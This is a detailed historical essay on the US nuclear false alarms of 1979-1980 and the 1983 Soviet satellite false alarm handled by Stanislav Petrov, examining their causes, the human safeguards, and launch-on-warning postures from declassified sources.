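Officers held about four routine calls a day in 1979 and twelve a day in the first half of 1980. The senators did not explain the increase. Officers held each of the 3,703 calls either because a sensor had detected something physical or because someone had moved or reconfigured a sensor.

These counts do not include equipment faults. NORAD staff told the senators that a computer or communications device sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, but NORAD kept no record of such faults before June 1980. The faults were far rarer than odd signals from the sensors, but one caused the June 1980 alarms.

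### The three levels of conference call

Four command posts took part in the calls: NORAD's in Colorado, Strategic Air Command's in Nebraska, the Pentagon's, and the Pentagon's alternate in Maryland. The infrared satellites and the new PAVE PAWS coastal radars sent their data directly to all four. Other radars, including BMEWS, sent data only to NORAD, which passed its analysis on to the other three. Officers at those three posts could therefore compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's processed results.

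The lowest level was the missile display conference, in which duty officers compared their data until NORAD's commander judged whether North America was under threat. If a threat seemed possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the highest-ranking US officer. It also started measures to protect the forces, such as launching airborne command posts. The highest level, the missile attack conference, included the President. By October 1980 nobody had called one for a real warning, although President Carter had joined a simulated one in October 1977, according to the National Security Archive (2024).

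Strategic Air Command's own procedure also let its duty officer send bomber crews to their aircraft on any indication of attack, without waiting for a conference. Harold Brown, Carter's Secretary of Defense, explained why in a June 1980 memo, *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980). The command had kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air in the 1950s and 1960s, but by 1980 they all waited on the ground, so crews had to react to every warning, however unlikely, or risk losing the aircraft.

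Hart and Goldwater list four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980, but there had been others. On 21 June 1978, a computer error in a radar called PARCS led to a seven-minute conference. William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, reported it in *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978). He noted that an attack had been very unlikely from the start because PARCS would be among the last sensors to detect one.

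### Mount Hebo, 3 October 1979

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre brought Odom into a threat assessment conference. A radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, had indicated a submarine-launched missile that would land in the sea 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), a memo to Brzezinski written the same day, Odom said he had wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes, and called it "a very chilling experience" to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system.

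Odom wrote that the rules required the Pentagon's duty officer to start a "NUCFLASH" call, which would have brought in Brzezinski, Brown and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered the call but decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Both reasons were good, but the second can reassure only someone who is prepared to wait until the predicted impact. Odom added that the White House could have had the President on the line instantly, but the data would have been too uncertain for a confident decision.

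The cause is less certain than most accounts suggest. Hart and Goldwater attributed the report to a rocket body in low orbit that was close to falling back to Earth. But Odom described the cause as undetermined in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979), written two days after the alarm. Investigators had found no malfunction, and further work had made a falling Soviet space object "look less probable" as the cause. The radar's software should also have been able to tell such an object from a missile. Odom thought the cause might never be known.

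The senators wrote a year later and may have seen the results of a longer investigation, but they gave no evidence for the rocket body. Odom's point about the software does not rule it out, because drag from the upper atmosphere makes the path of a falling object hard to predict, and software may fail to match it to a known orbit. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit prompted by the false alarms, also found that NORAD's computers were too weak to track most of the 4,000 or so space objects in its catalogue by the most accurate methods. A few weeks before the Mount Hebo alarm, the PARCS radar had reported a track with "high confidence" that turned out to be a falling space object. A rocket body remains a plausible explanation for Mount Hebo, but the published evidence does not settle it.

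GAO repeats the rocket-body explanation and then, a page later, attributes the alarm of 15 March 1980 to the Mount Hebo radar. This is almost certainly an error, since GAO's own list places the radar incident in October.

Odom used the alarm to question US nuclear strategy. The war plan had recently gained a launch-under-attack option, which relied on the Minuteman missiles in their silos. According to the National Security Archive (2019), Odom objected that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that the silos were under attack, and that the US missiles would hit empty Soviet silos.

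### The test data of 9 November 1979

Five weeks later, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack. A test scenario had somehow entered the live warning system, which automatically sent it to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. According to Brown's report to Carter, which Odom forwarded with *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. A headline in a later National Security Archive collection gives 1,400 missiles, a figure that may also include land-launched missiles.

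The scenario was particularly dangerous because its designers had meant it to look real. In *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015), Wright says the pattern matched an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The 1960 alarm was recognised as false because it lacked impact predictions, but the simulated attack included the details of a real one, so checking whether it looked plausible would not have been enough to identify it as false.

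According to Brown, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that the data coming directly from the sensors did not match NORAD's display. The satellites and their data links were working normally but showed no launches, and the radars showed no missiles in flight. The Pentagon's command centre called a threat assessment conference, which judged the alarm false in less than six minutes.

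Other accounts give different times. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data was on the live system for three minutes and that NORAD made its assessment at eight minutes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* reports that NORAD noticed and corrected the error in three minutes. The figures may differ partly because they measure different things, such as how long the data stayed on the system and when NORAD gave its formal judgement.

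NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the President's airborne command post took off from Andrews Air Force Base without him. Some accounts add that nuclear forces went on alert, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) describes missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their aircraft. But Brown told Carter that commanders had not activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown's version is more likely. He had reason to play the alarm down, but a false statement about this in a secret report to the President would have been a serious risk for him.

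According to the National Security Archive, staff were running attack-simulation software to test NORAD's new computers when the simulation passed into the warning display. The press reported instead that someone had loaded the wrong tape. In March 1980, NORAD's commander, James Hartinger, still could not say whether a person, a computer or both had caused the error, and NORAD could not reproduce it.

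NORAD officers told Senator Hart in December 1979 that they had seen the danger of running tests on that computer and had asked for a separate one. Their request had failed for lack of funds.

The alarm also caused a diplomatic quarrel. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by press reports that nobody had told the top US leaders at the time. US officials suspected he had another motive, because NATO was about to decide whether to put new nuclear missiles in Europe. The State Department's *Soviets and the False Missile Alert* (1979) instructed diplomats to assure the allies that human judgement could override such malfunctions. Washington's reply to Moscow called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on the Soviet Union, found the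 tone insulting. He wrote privately that such false alerts were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me".

### Soviet missile tests, March 1980

The next conference concerned real missiles. On the evening of 14 March 1980 in Washington (15 March in Universal Time), Soviet forces launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of their training. The launches were not unusual, but for one missile the computers calculated a "threat fan" that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

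A threat fan is the area in which a missile might land, given what the sensors have measured so far. It can be very large early in a flight, because the missile's range depends on its speed when the motor stops, and small errors in the measured direction grow with distance. The fan shrinks as the track gets longer. In this case the conference ended after five minutes, when officers established that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, on Russia's Pacific coast.

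In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980), Odom wrote that the officers might have avoided the conference but that calling it was prudent. He wrote that it began at 21:32. Strategic Air Command had changed its readiness at 21:30, and the President's airborne command post began to roll at 21:32. Odom mentions two missiles, while Hart and Goldwater counted four, but he wrote within a day and may not have had the full number.

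The missiles were real, so a second type of sensor would not have prevented this alarm. At first, officers did not have a long enough track of them.

### The failed chip, May and June 1980

On 28 May 1980, Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 incoming missiles for six seconds. At almost the same time, 9,000 appeared at the alternate command centre in Maryland. Officers recognised the figures as an error and took no action, and NORAD began a technical investigation. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's memo to Carter of 7 June, covers this incident and the two longer alarms that followed.

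The first of these came early on 3 June. The best reconstruction is Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), which combines Brown's memo, the Senate report and Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), a NORAD talking paper. Hart and Goldwater's Senate report gives the time of the first display as about 2:26 a.m. in Washington. NORAD's paper gives 05:25 without identifying the time zone. The table follows Podvig in taking the hours from Washington time and the minutes from NORAD's paper.

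| Time | Event on 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|
| 02:21 | The Pentagon's display shows missiles marked as no threat, then clears within seconds |
| 02:25 | Strategic Air Command's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later 200 |
| 02:27 | Strategic Air Command sounds the alarm, and crews go to their aircraft and start the engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
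| 02:29 | Strategic Air Command's display has cleared, and crews shut down the engines but stay on board |
| 02:31 | The same display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 02:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 02:39 | The Pentagon calls a missile display conference |
| 02:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 02:49 | The Pentagon raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
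| 02:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 02:57 | The conference ends |
| 02:58 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

The 02:29 entry is partly Podvig's inference, because Brown's memo does not mention that the engines stopped. Hart and Goldwater also describe a telephone call from Strategic Air Command to NORAD right after the first display, which no other account includes.

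According to Hart and Goldwater, officers had reason to doubt what they saw because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were getting different numbers. Brown reported that soon after 02:39, the Pentagon's display even showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed. The fault was far easier to recognize than the November test data had been.

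The alarm's 33-minute duration is therefore hard to explain. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure that everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig rightly finds this "way too generous". NORAD had assessed the information as false nine minutes earlier, and such a conference automatically sends aircraft into the air, which makes it a poor way to tell people that there is no threat.

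Pacific Command's aircraft took off because officers had called the conference, and it stayed in the air for several hours. The President's airborne command post had taxied into position when the first warning arrived. According to a Defense Department fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to Brown with questions from Carter, the senior watch officer held that plane on the ground because the missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's display.

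A State Department memo, *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack* (Bartholomew, 1980), lists each June alarm as lasting about three minutes. That figure probably mistakenly reflects the time officers needed to recognise the error, which Brown put at two to three minutes.

### The repeat on 6 June

After the first alarm, Carter asked Brzezinski what had put the missiles on the display. In *Missile Warning Incident* (1980), Brzezinski answered that nobody knew yet. NORAD installed a program to catch the error if it happened again, returned its computers to their 3 June configuration, and tried to reproduce the error. The Pentagon, NORAD and Strategic Air Command also set up a permanently open telephone line so that officers could override a false display at once.

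On the afternoon of 6 June the error came back, and the new program did not catch it. Hart and Goldwater put the first display at 3:38 p.m. in Washington. NORAD's paper has 19:49, which in Universal Time would be 3:49 p.m., so the accounts may differ by 11 minutes. By NORAD's clock, the events were as follows:

- At 19:49, Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,000 land-based missiles. A few seconds later, the Pentagon saw 6 and the alternate centre 2,020.
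- At 19:51, Strategic Air Command sent crews to their aircraft again, and the Pentagon called a missile display conference.
- At about 19:52, NORAD reported that there was no attack.
- At 19:53, the conference ended.
- At 20:03, the false displays stopped.
- At 20:06, Strategic Air Command ended its alert.

The Pentagon handled the 6 June alarm much better than the one on 3 June. Its conference lasted two minutes, and the President's airborne command post did not move. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, confirms that officers did not escalate to a threat assessment conference, so GAO's list is probably wrong to include 6 June as a fifth such conference.

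Strategic Air Command reacted almost as it had before. Podvig asks why it sounded the alarm again when everyone knew the system was producing errors, and why it then waited 13 minutes after the conference to stand down. The wait is hard to defend, but the alarm is less so, because a known fault does not rule out a real attack, and Brown worried that repeated false alarms would lead officers to ignore a real warning. Hart and Goldwater had a similar concern. They noted "an air of confusion" on 3 June after officers decided the data were wrong, and asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data.

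### How zeros became missiles

NORAD continuously sent a message to the other command posts so that each could check that its line was working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A minicomputer called a multiplexer put NORAD's data into this format and sent it out.

In June 1980, a chip in the multiplexer changed some of the zeros in messages to command posts into 2s. The 2s appeared at random positions in the messages and at random command posts. A field that should have read 000 became 002 or 200, and 0000 could become 2020. The receiving display then showed 2, 200 or 2,020 missiles.

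The appendix to the Senate report identifies the chip as a 74175, a standard part that stores four bits. In the usual binary code for decimal digits, 0 is 0000 and 2 is 0010, so one wrong bit turns a 0 into a 2. If the multiplexer used that code, a single faulty bit would explain 2, 200, 220, 2,000 and 2,020. It would not explain the 9,000 missiles on 28 May or the 6 on 6 June, which Podvig also found puzzling, because 9 (1001) and 6 (0110) each need two wrong bits.

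NORAD's own display received its data by another route and never showed the false missiles. NORAD's officers could therefore report with confidence that there was no attack, but they could not see the false data their equipment was sending to everyone else.

Investigators were fairly sure, but not certain, that the chip was to blame. Outside laboratories examined tarnish on its pins and ruled that out as the cause. In July, Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD's tests had not made the chip fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. The fault had appeared three times in ten days and then could not be reproduced. This is common with intermittent faults, but it meant that passing a test could not prove the equipment was sound.

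### Brzezinski's night-time call

Robert Gates, who worked on the White House national security staff and later became Secretary of Defense, told the most famous story from these alarms in a 1996 memoir. Odom rang Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski told him to make sure that Strategic Air Command was launching its planes, and waited for confirmation before calling the President. Odom rang again and reported 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

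Gates attributed the alarm to exercise tapes, so in 2012 the National Security Archive dated the call to 9 November 1979. *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball 2019), updated in 2020 after new documents were released, moved the call to 3 June 1980 but still gave the simulated attack as the cause. That cause is inconsistent with the June date because the simulation was part of the November alarm.

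June fits the other details better. The 3 June alarm began before 2:30 a.m., and its displays of 200 and then 2,020 missiles resemble Odom's two figures. The first press report on the November alarm, summarised in NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), places it in the morning, which suggests but does not prove that it happened in daytime.

June doesn't fit all the evidence either. Odom wrote to Brzezinski about the conference on 3 June, "I monitored the call last night – eerie", which is an odd thing to write to someone he had woken three times during the same alarm. Gates also heard the story from Brzezinski and wrote it down some 16 years later. If the call happened as described, it was probably in June, but the story may combine details from several alarms. If the June date is right, Brzezinski may have been preparing to recommend retaliation after NORAD had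 already judged the information false.

### The repairs

NORAD and the Pentagon made changes after both alarms, most of them in the second half of 1980.

| Weakness | Change |
|---|---|
| Staff tested software on the live warning computers | A separate test centre in Colorado Springs, at a cost of $16 million |
| The line-check message looked like an attack warning | A standard test message without any missile numbers |
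| Nobody checked outgoing messages against the original data | Programs that trace each message through its preparation, and error-detecting codes |
| NORAD could not see what it was sending | A display of outgoing messages, and an alarm whenever one reports an attack |
| Strategic Air Command alerted crews on any indication | Under most conditions, its duty officer first compares NORAD's data with the direct sensor data |

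An error-detecting code is a number that the sender calculates from a message and attaches to it. The receiver repeats the calculation, and a different result shows that the message changed on the way. The code would have caught the false 2s only if the sender had calculated it before the message reached the faulty chip.

While engineers worked on these changes, NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, losing some displays for detailed attack assessment. Technicians also checked more than 3,000 wires and corrected several wiring errors. On 13 June the commands held a conference call to make sure everyone understood the interim warning procedures, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980).

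The new line-check message was probably the best repair, because it removed the danger that one wrong digit could turn a routine message into a report of an attack, instead of adding another check. The new rule for Strategic Air Command also matters, since on both days in June the direct sensor data would have given its duty officer a reason to wait.

None of these changes would have prevented the Mount Hebo alarm or the one in March. A PAVE PAWS radar in California replaced the Mount Hebo radar, but GAO warned that the system could still report launches that had not happened, because nobody can design for every exception.

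Investigators disagreed about the causes. Hart and Goldwater complained that NORAD had to buy its computers under the same rules as a payroll office, and that the computers were therefore obsolete before they entered service. GAO found no link between these rules and the alarms, which it blamed on faulty procedures and insufficient checks on outgoing messages. It attributed the computer system's wider problems to years of divided management and an order to use standard military computers that did not suit NORAD's needs. The system was five years late and had 84 computers with more than ten million software instructions.

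### Did the human safeguards work?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the total system worked properly", because people had recognised the machines' errors and prevented any irrevocable step. Brown had similarly told Carter in November 1979 that the system was "fundamentally sound".

By 7 June 1980 he was less comfortable, and wrote to Carter that the new alarms "weaken further my confidence in the computer system" and that the situation was "very serious", though he still trusted the safeguards. He also wanted to be "brutally honest internally" while keeping publicity to a minimum. Six days later, in suggested answers to questions about the alarms, he wrote that human safeguards would catch all false alerts, whatever their cause, and that there was "no chance" that anyone would take an irretrievable step on ambiguous computer information. In July he warned Carter that an unrelated fault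 might one day cause another false alert.

The evidence supports part of this claim. In all four cases officers recognised fairly quickly that there was no attack, and nobody sent nuclear-armed bombers into the air. But the evidence does not support "no chance", because a few successes in peacetime cannot show that officers would catch every future error, and Brown himself expected new kinds of error.

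Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, criticised the official view in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the outcome depended partly on favourable circumstances. If Soviet missile tests had taken place during one of the computer alarms, or if there had been a serious crisis with Moscow, officers might have been readier to believe the warning and launch the bombers. The first coincidence is plausible, since real Soviet launches in March 1980 led to a threat assessment conference without any computer fault. If the faulty chip had reported 200 missiles at that moment, the satellites would have shown real launches too, and officers would have lost their best reason for dismissing the display.

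Sagan also argued that the alarms were symptoms of a badly designed command system, and that officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a careless individual. He called them "normal accidents", failures that complex systems will produce from time to time however careful their operators are. The refused request for a separate test computer is good evidence for his view that the organisation was at fault, as is the line-check message, whose design made a small fault look like an attack. The repairs suggest that NORAD could learn from its mistakes, though it learned that it needed a test computer only after an alarm that its own staff had foreseen.

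Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of US nuclear posture, was more concerned that the launch-under-attack option weakened an older safeguard, the requirement to confirm that a Soviet attack was under way or had already happened. Without it, officers would have to expose a false alarm within the time the President had to decide, which Gates gives as three to seven minutes. They usually developed strong doubts within that time, but formal answers took longer. On 9 November NORAD needed up to eight minutes, and on 3 June its formal "no" came 29 minutes after the first display, about the flight time of a land-based missile.

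On 3 June, NORAD said informally after three minutes that its sensors showed nothing. Probably no President would have ordered a launch against that advice, given an alarm so incoherent. This argument is weaker for the November scenario, which differed from a real attack only in that the sensors did not show one.

Inside the White House, Odom reached conclusions similar to Blair's. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, a memo to Brzezinski after the 6 June alarm, he wrote that the Joint Chiefs and Strategic Air Command "cannot be left to review the problems alone" and asked for an outside commission. He compared the US war plan to those of Germany and Russia in 1914, which nobody could reverse once begun. He argued that the United States should be able to absorb a large attack and respond at a time of its choosing, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". According to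 the State Department's Office of the Historian, the alarms deepened White House concerns about command and control. Carter signed directives on the continuity of government and on the use of nuclear weapons that summer.

The precautions carried a risk that neither Brown's assurances nor the repairs addressed. Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers might see a US alert on their warning systems and respond with an alert of their own. A defence official could not rule it out, and said, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do."

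## Sunlight on clouds and the Soviet satellites, 1983

The Soviet warning system had its best-known false alarm three years later. Shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, a computer south of Moscow reported a missile launch from the United States, and then several more. It was processing data from Oko ("eye"), the first Soviet satellite system for detecting missile launches. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected from high clouds over Montana resembled the glow of burning rocket motors. Oko's designers had chosen an unusual view of the Earth partly to avoid such reflections.

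### Looking past the edge of the Earth

The Soviet Oko satellites looked sideways at the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. US warning satellites looked down and had to detect missiles against sunlit cloud, sea and snow.

Podvig (1994), in *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System*, worked out the geometry. The line of sight from the satellite to the missile continues beyond the missile. If it runs on into space, the background is dark. If it runs into a cloud, the background may be bright. The line clears the clouds only if the satellite is low in the sky as seen from the missile. The greatest angle above the horizontal at which this works, α, follows from a simple formula:

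cos α = (R + height of clouds) / (R + height of missile)

Here R is the Earth's radius, 6,378 km. For clouds at 10 km and a missile whose motor burns out at 200 km, α is about 14 degrees. Podvig gives a range of 12 to 15 degrees.

This view also simplified the detector. Missiles launched from anywhere in a strip of land about 3,000 km wide would appear within a band only 0.1 degrees high, so a single row of detectors could cover the band without scanning. But the satellite had to keep its aim accurate to better than 0.1 degrees.

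The low angle was also supposed to weaken any reflections that reached the detector. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, explain that light from clouds near the Earth's edge crosses a long stretch of air, which absorbs part of it. Absorption is strongest in certain infrared bands, such as those of water vapour and carbon dioxide near 2.7 micrometres. US designers chose such bands for their satellites, and Forden and colleagues write that the Soviet designers seem to have done the same.

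To get the sideways view, the satellites used long elliptical orbits called Molniya orbits. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, gives a lowest point of about 600 km, a highest point of about 39,700 km and a period of just under 12 hours. Each Oko satellite moved slowly near the top of its orbit and could watch the US missile fields from there for about six hours a day.

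Four satellites were enough for continuous coverage, but the design called for nine so that more than one could observe at any time. This made it less likely that direct sunlight or reflections from clouds would blind all of them at once. If the designers added satellites for that reason, they knew that sunlight could prevent a satellite from detecting a missile, but the published accounts do not establish whether they also expected it to cause false detections.

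The system was also unreliable. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. The early satellites carried a self-destruct charge that went off if they lost contact with the ground, and 11 of 31 blew up that way before engineers removed the charges in 1983. Until early 1981 the satellites' paths were too far west to detect launches from the operational US missile fields, and they probably monitored test launches from California.

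According to Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), the military formally accepted Oko for service in December 1982, nine months before the alarm. Seven satellites were working in September 1983. Forden and colleagues give nine, but Podvig's launch records show that the system did not have nine until 1987. In the months before the alarm, one new satellite failed after less than four months and another never reached its working orbit.

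### The alignment on 26 September

The satellite on watch was Cosmos 1382, then near the top of its orbit. According to Forden and colleagues, the Sun was directly behind Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main US missile field, as seen from the satellite.

Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, so only a little of it reaches any one observer. But at a shallow angle, a cloud can act more like a mirror. Light that arrives a few degrees above the horizontal leaves at the same angle on the far side, as when a wet road reflects a low Sun into drivers' eyes. A level cloud therefore reflects the Sun to a satellite when the two are equally high above opposite horizons. Oko's satellites watched from within about 15 degrees of the horizontal, so the Sun had to be equally low.

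The reflection was stronger because the clouds were high, above most of the air that would have absorbed the light on its way in or out. The low viewing angle, which the designers had relied on to weaken reflections, strengthened them under these conditions. As sunlight reflected off different clouds, the computer reported one launch after another.

The alarm came three days after the autumn equinox, when the Sun can line up with the satellites and the missile fields. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* suggests that this may have been the first such alignment since Oko entered service. But the system had already been through a spring equinox, when the Sun follows almost the same path across the sky. The alarm therefore probably required high cloud in the right place as well as the alignment.

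### What Petrov knew and did

Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the satellites' control centre, about 70 km south-west of Moscow. The computer first reported a single launch. A few minutes later it reported several, which raised the warning to "missile attack", and the count eventually reached five. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction, but the satellite images did not confirm a launch. Petrov told the command post above him that he considered the alarm false.

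Podvig lists the other reasons for this judgement, drawing on Petrov's later account. Petrov thought a surprise attack unlikely, even though relations were tense and the United States was about to put new missiles in Europe. He expected a real attack to be massive. He also knew that the system was new and that false alarms happened.

The small number of reported missiles became the famous part of the story. Forden quotes Petrov: "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". His argument was reasonable but fragile, because the number depended on how many clouds caught the light. The images were better evidence because they bore directly on whether anything had been launched, although they came from the same satellite as the alarm.

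Accounts differ on what Petrov did with the warning. In Forden's version, he refused to pass it to his superiors. According to Podvig, the computer had already sent it automatically to the next command post, and it apparently went on to the General Staff, at the top of the military chain. Forden, Podvig and Postol also allow for this in a joint article, because Petrov's later account suggests that the General Staff were calling him for more information. So he probably contradicted a warning his superiors already had, rather than withholding it. This took some courage, because Oko's designers took pride in leaving the assessment to computers.

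Petrov came to believe that the investigators wanted to make him a scapegoat rather than admit that the military had rushed a flawed system into service.

None of the published accounts includes the radar operators' own reports. Their screens should have been empty. The Soviet radars stood on Soviet territory and could not see over the horizon, so they gave only 10 to 15 minutes' warning of a land-based missile. Empty screens therefore could not rule out a real attack for the first half of the missile's flight or more, and settling the question sooner required other evidence. Hendrickx, in *EKS*, a detailed study of Russia's newer warning satellites, thinks officers higher up could well have called off the alarm once the radars failed to confirm it.

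### The evidence for the sunlight explanation

The best evidence comes from a high-level commission that reported to the Soviet defence minister. It reportedly concluded that Oko's software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting conditions. The commission's report is not public, and Podvig takes the finding from articles that Yuri Votintsev, a retired Soviet general, published in 1993.

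The explanation that sunlight reflected off clouds over Montana is a later reconstruction. Forden and colleagues call it a "guess" and cite no weather records. Hendrickx gives a different version, in which the setting Sun blinded the satellite directly.

The reported hour is also hard to reconcile with the alignment. Shortly after midnight in Moscow, it was early afternoon in Montana, and by calculation the Sun was about 40 degrees above the horizon at Malmstrom. The Sun would have had to be much lower to be behind the base as seen from the satellite, or to be reflected toward it by level cloud there, as by a mirror. It was low enough between about 4:00 and 5:30 a.m. Moscow time. The hour may be wrong, the light may have come from cloud elsewhere, or the alignment may have been looser than the published description.

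A semi-official Russian history dates what seems to be the same false alarm to July 1983. That date is probably a mistake, since Petrov's account and most others give September. If July were right, sunlight could still be the cause, but an explanation that depends on the equinox would fail.

Sunlight probably caused the software's false alarm, but the exact path of the light is much less certain than many retellings suggest.

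### Could the alarm have led to a launch?

Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a report for the research organisation RAND, breaks the danger of a false alarm into steps that must all happen. In simplified form:

rate of mistaken launches = rate of serious false alarms × share that senior leaders come to believe × chance that they respond by launching

Barrett treats calm periods and crises separately, because in a crisis even a weak alarm can become dangerous if officers cannot explain it before leaders have to decide.

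Forden is mainly concerned with the second factor. He suggests that Soviet commanders may have hesitated because the data came from a new system. But he argues that the Soviet Union might have fired its missiles by mistake if the reflections had looked like hundreds of launches instead of five.

Podvig considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated", chiefly because of the third factor. Petrov's centre was at the bottom of the chain, below the command posts of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Only the General Staff could bring in the political leaders. Podvig finds no evidence that any of these posts was ready to treat the alarm as real.

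Even if Soviet leaders had believed the alarm, they could not have launched straight away. In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order until the leadership issued a "preliminary command", which made it possible to transmit one. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. On this account, the 1983 alarm would at worst have led to a preliminary command but no launch, because there would have been no explosions to confirm an attack.

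Podvig attributes this arrangement to the late warning from Soviet radars. Satellites could detect a launch earlier, but a leader who wanted radar confirmation had to wait for it. In *A Route to Armageddon*, a set of lecture slides on Russian early warning, Postol (2022) estimates that detecting an attack, consulting, transmitting the order and firing the missiles would take 7 to 13 minutes. With 10 to 15 minutes of radar warning, this would leave at most eight minutes for a decision, and possibly none. Soviet planners therefore prepared to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. In the early 1980s they began hardening missiles so that some could launch during an attack, but the procedure still required explosions first.

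Earlier Soviet false alarms support his view that an alert could reach the top of the chain of command without triggering a response. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran its combat computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The simulated attack from China appeared at every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army cancelled the alert about seven minutes before the predicted impact. In March 1979, a computer processed a US missile path used for calibration as a real one. Neither false alarm activated the procedure for retaliation.

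In another incident, in the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Nearly all of them recognised the order as a mistake, but one division obeyed it.

The dispute over Soviet launch posture is harder to settle. In 1994 Podvig wrote that launch on warning had long been a significant part of Soviet strategy, and that the Soviet Union became able to do it in 1982, when the satellites joined the command system. He still accepts that launch on warning was technically possible, but no longer thinks the Soviet Union planned to rely on it. His later view rests largely on interviews with former insiders and a book by one of them. He writes that documents on Soviet nuclear accidents are "virtually nonexistent".

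Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, disagrees, at least about the present. In *Stabilizing Decisions*, Dvorkin (2015) lists launch on warning among the kinds of strike that emerged in the Cold War and sees no reason to think current strategies have discarded it. He urged both presidents to give it up. The disagreement may be partly about terminology. Writers often use the Russian term *otvetno-vstrechny udar* for launch on warning, but Gennady Khromov, a Soviet defence official whom Podvig interviewed, said it meant a launch after the first warheads had landed.

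Postol goes further than Dvorkin and claims that short warning times have forced Russia into a posture in which its missiles would launch automatically under certain conditions. The Soviet Union built a backup system, Perimeter, that could send launch orders by rocket if the normal links failed. According to Podvig, Soviet officials discussed a fully automatic mode in the 1980s, but the idea lacked support among the leaders and the system never operated that way.

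Russia's published doctrine has since moved towards Dvorkin's position. In the 2020 version, Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are attacking it or its allies. A 2024 version extends this to a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig accepts that this clearly allows launch on warning, but suspects that it is partly meant to keep an attacker uncertain.

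Podvig's account is more convincing for the night of 26 September. An alarm for five missiles, with no images to support it and a duty officer who called it false, was unlikely to bring the Soviet Union close to a launch. Podvig's argument is less reassuring about an alarm for hundreds. A preliminary command would have removed the physical barrier to a launch, and restraint would then have depended on the leaders' willingness to wait for an explosion. They might well have waited, but no known Soviet false alarm tested this.

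### A second viewing angle

In March 1984, six months after the alarm, the Soviet Union launched Cosmos 1546, its first operational warning satellite in geostationary orbit, which US warning satellites already used. From a fixed position over the Atlantic, at 24 degrees west, it watched the US missile fields continuously. It was an ordinary Oko satellite and still looked past the edge of the Earth, but from a different direction than the earlier satellites, so the Sun was unlikely to produce the same reflection in both views at once.

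The new position was particularly helpful for watching Malmstrom. By calculation, a satellite at 24 degrees west is almost 7 degrees below the horizon there, so the curve of the Earth hides any cloud over the base. A missile comes into view only after climbing about 45 km. Cloud elsewhere could still cause problems, and Podvig notes that direct sunlight and reflections could affect the geostationary satellite too.

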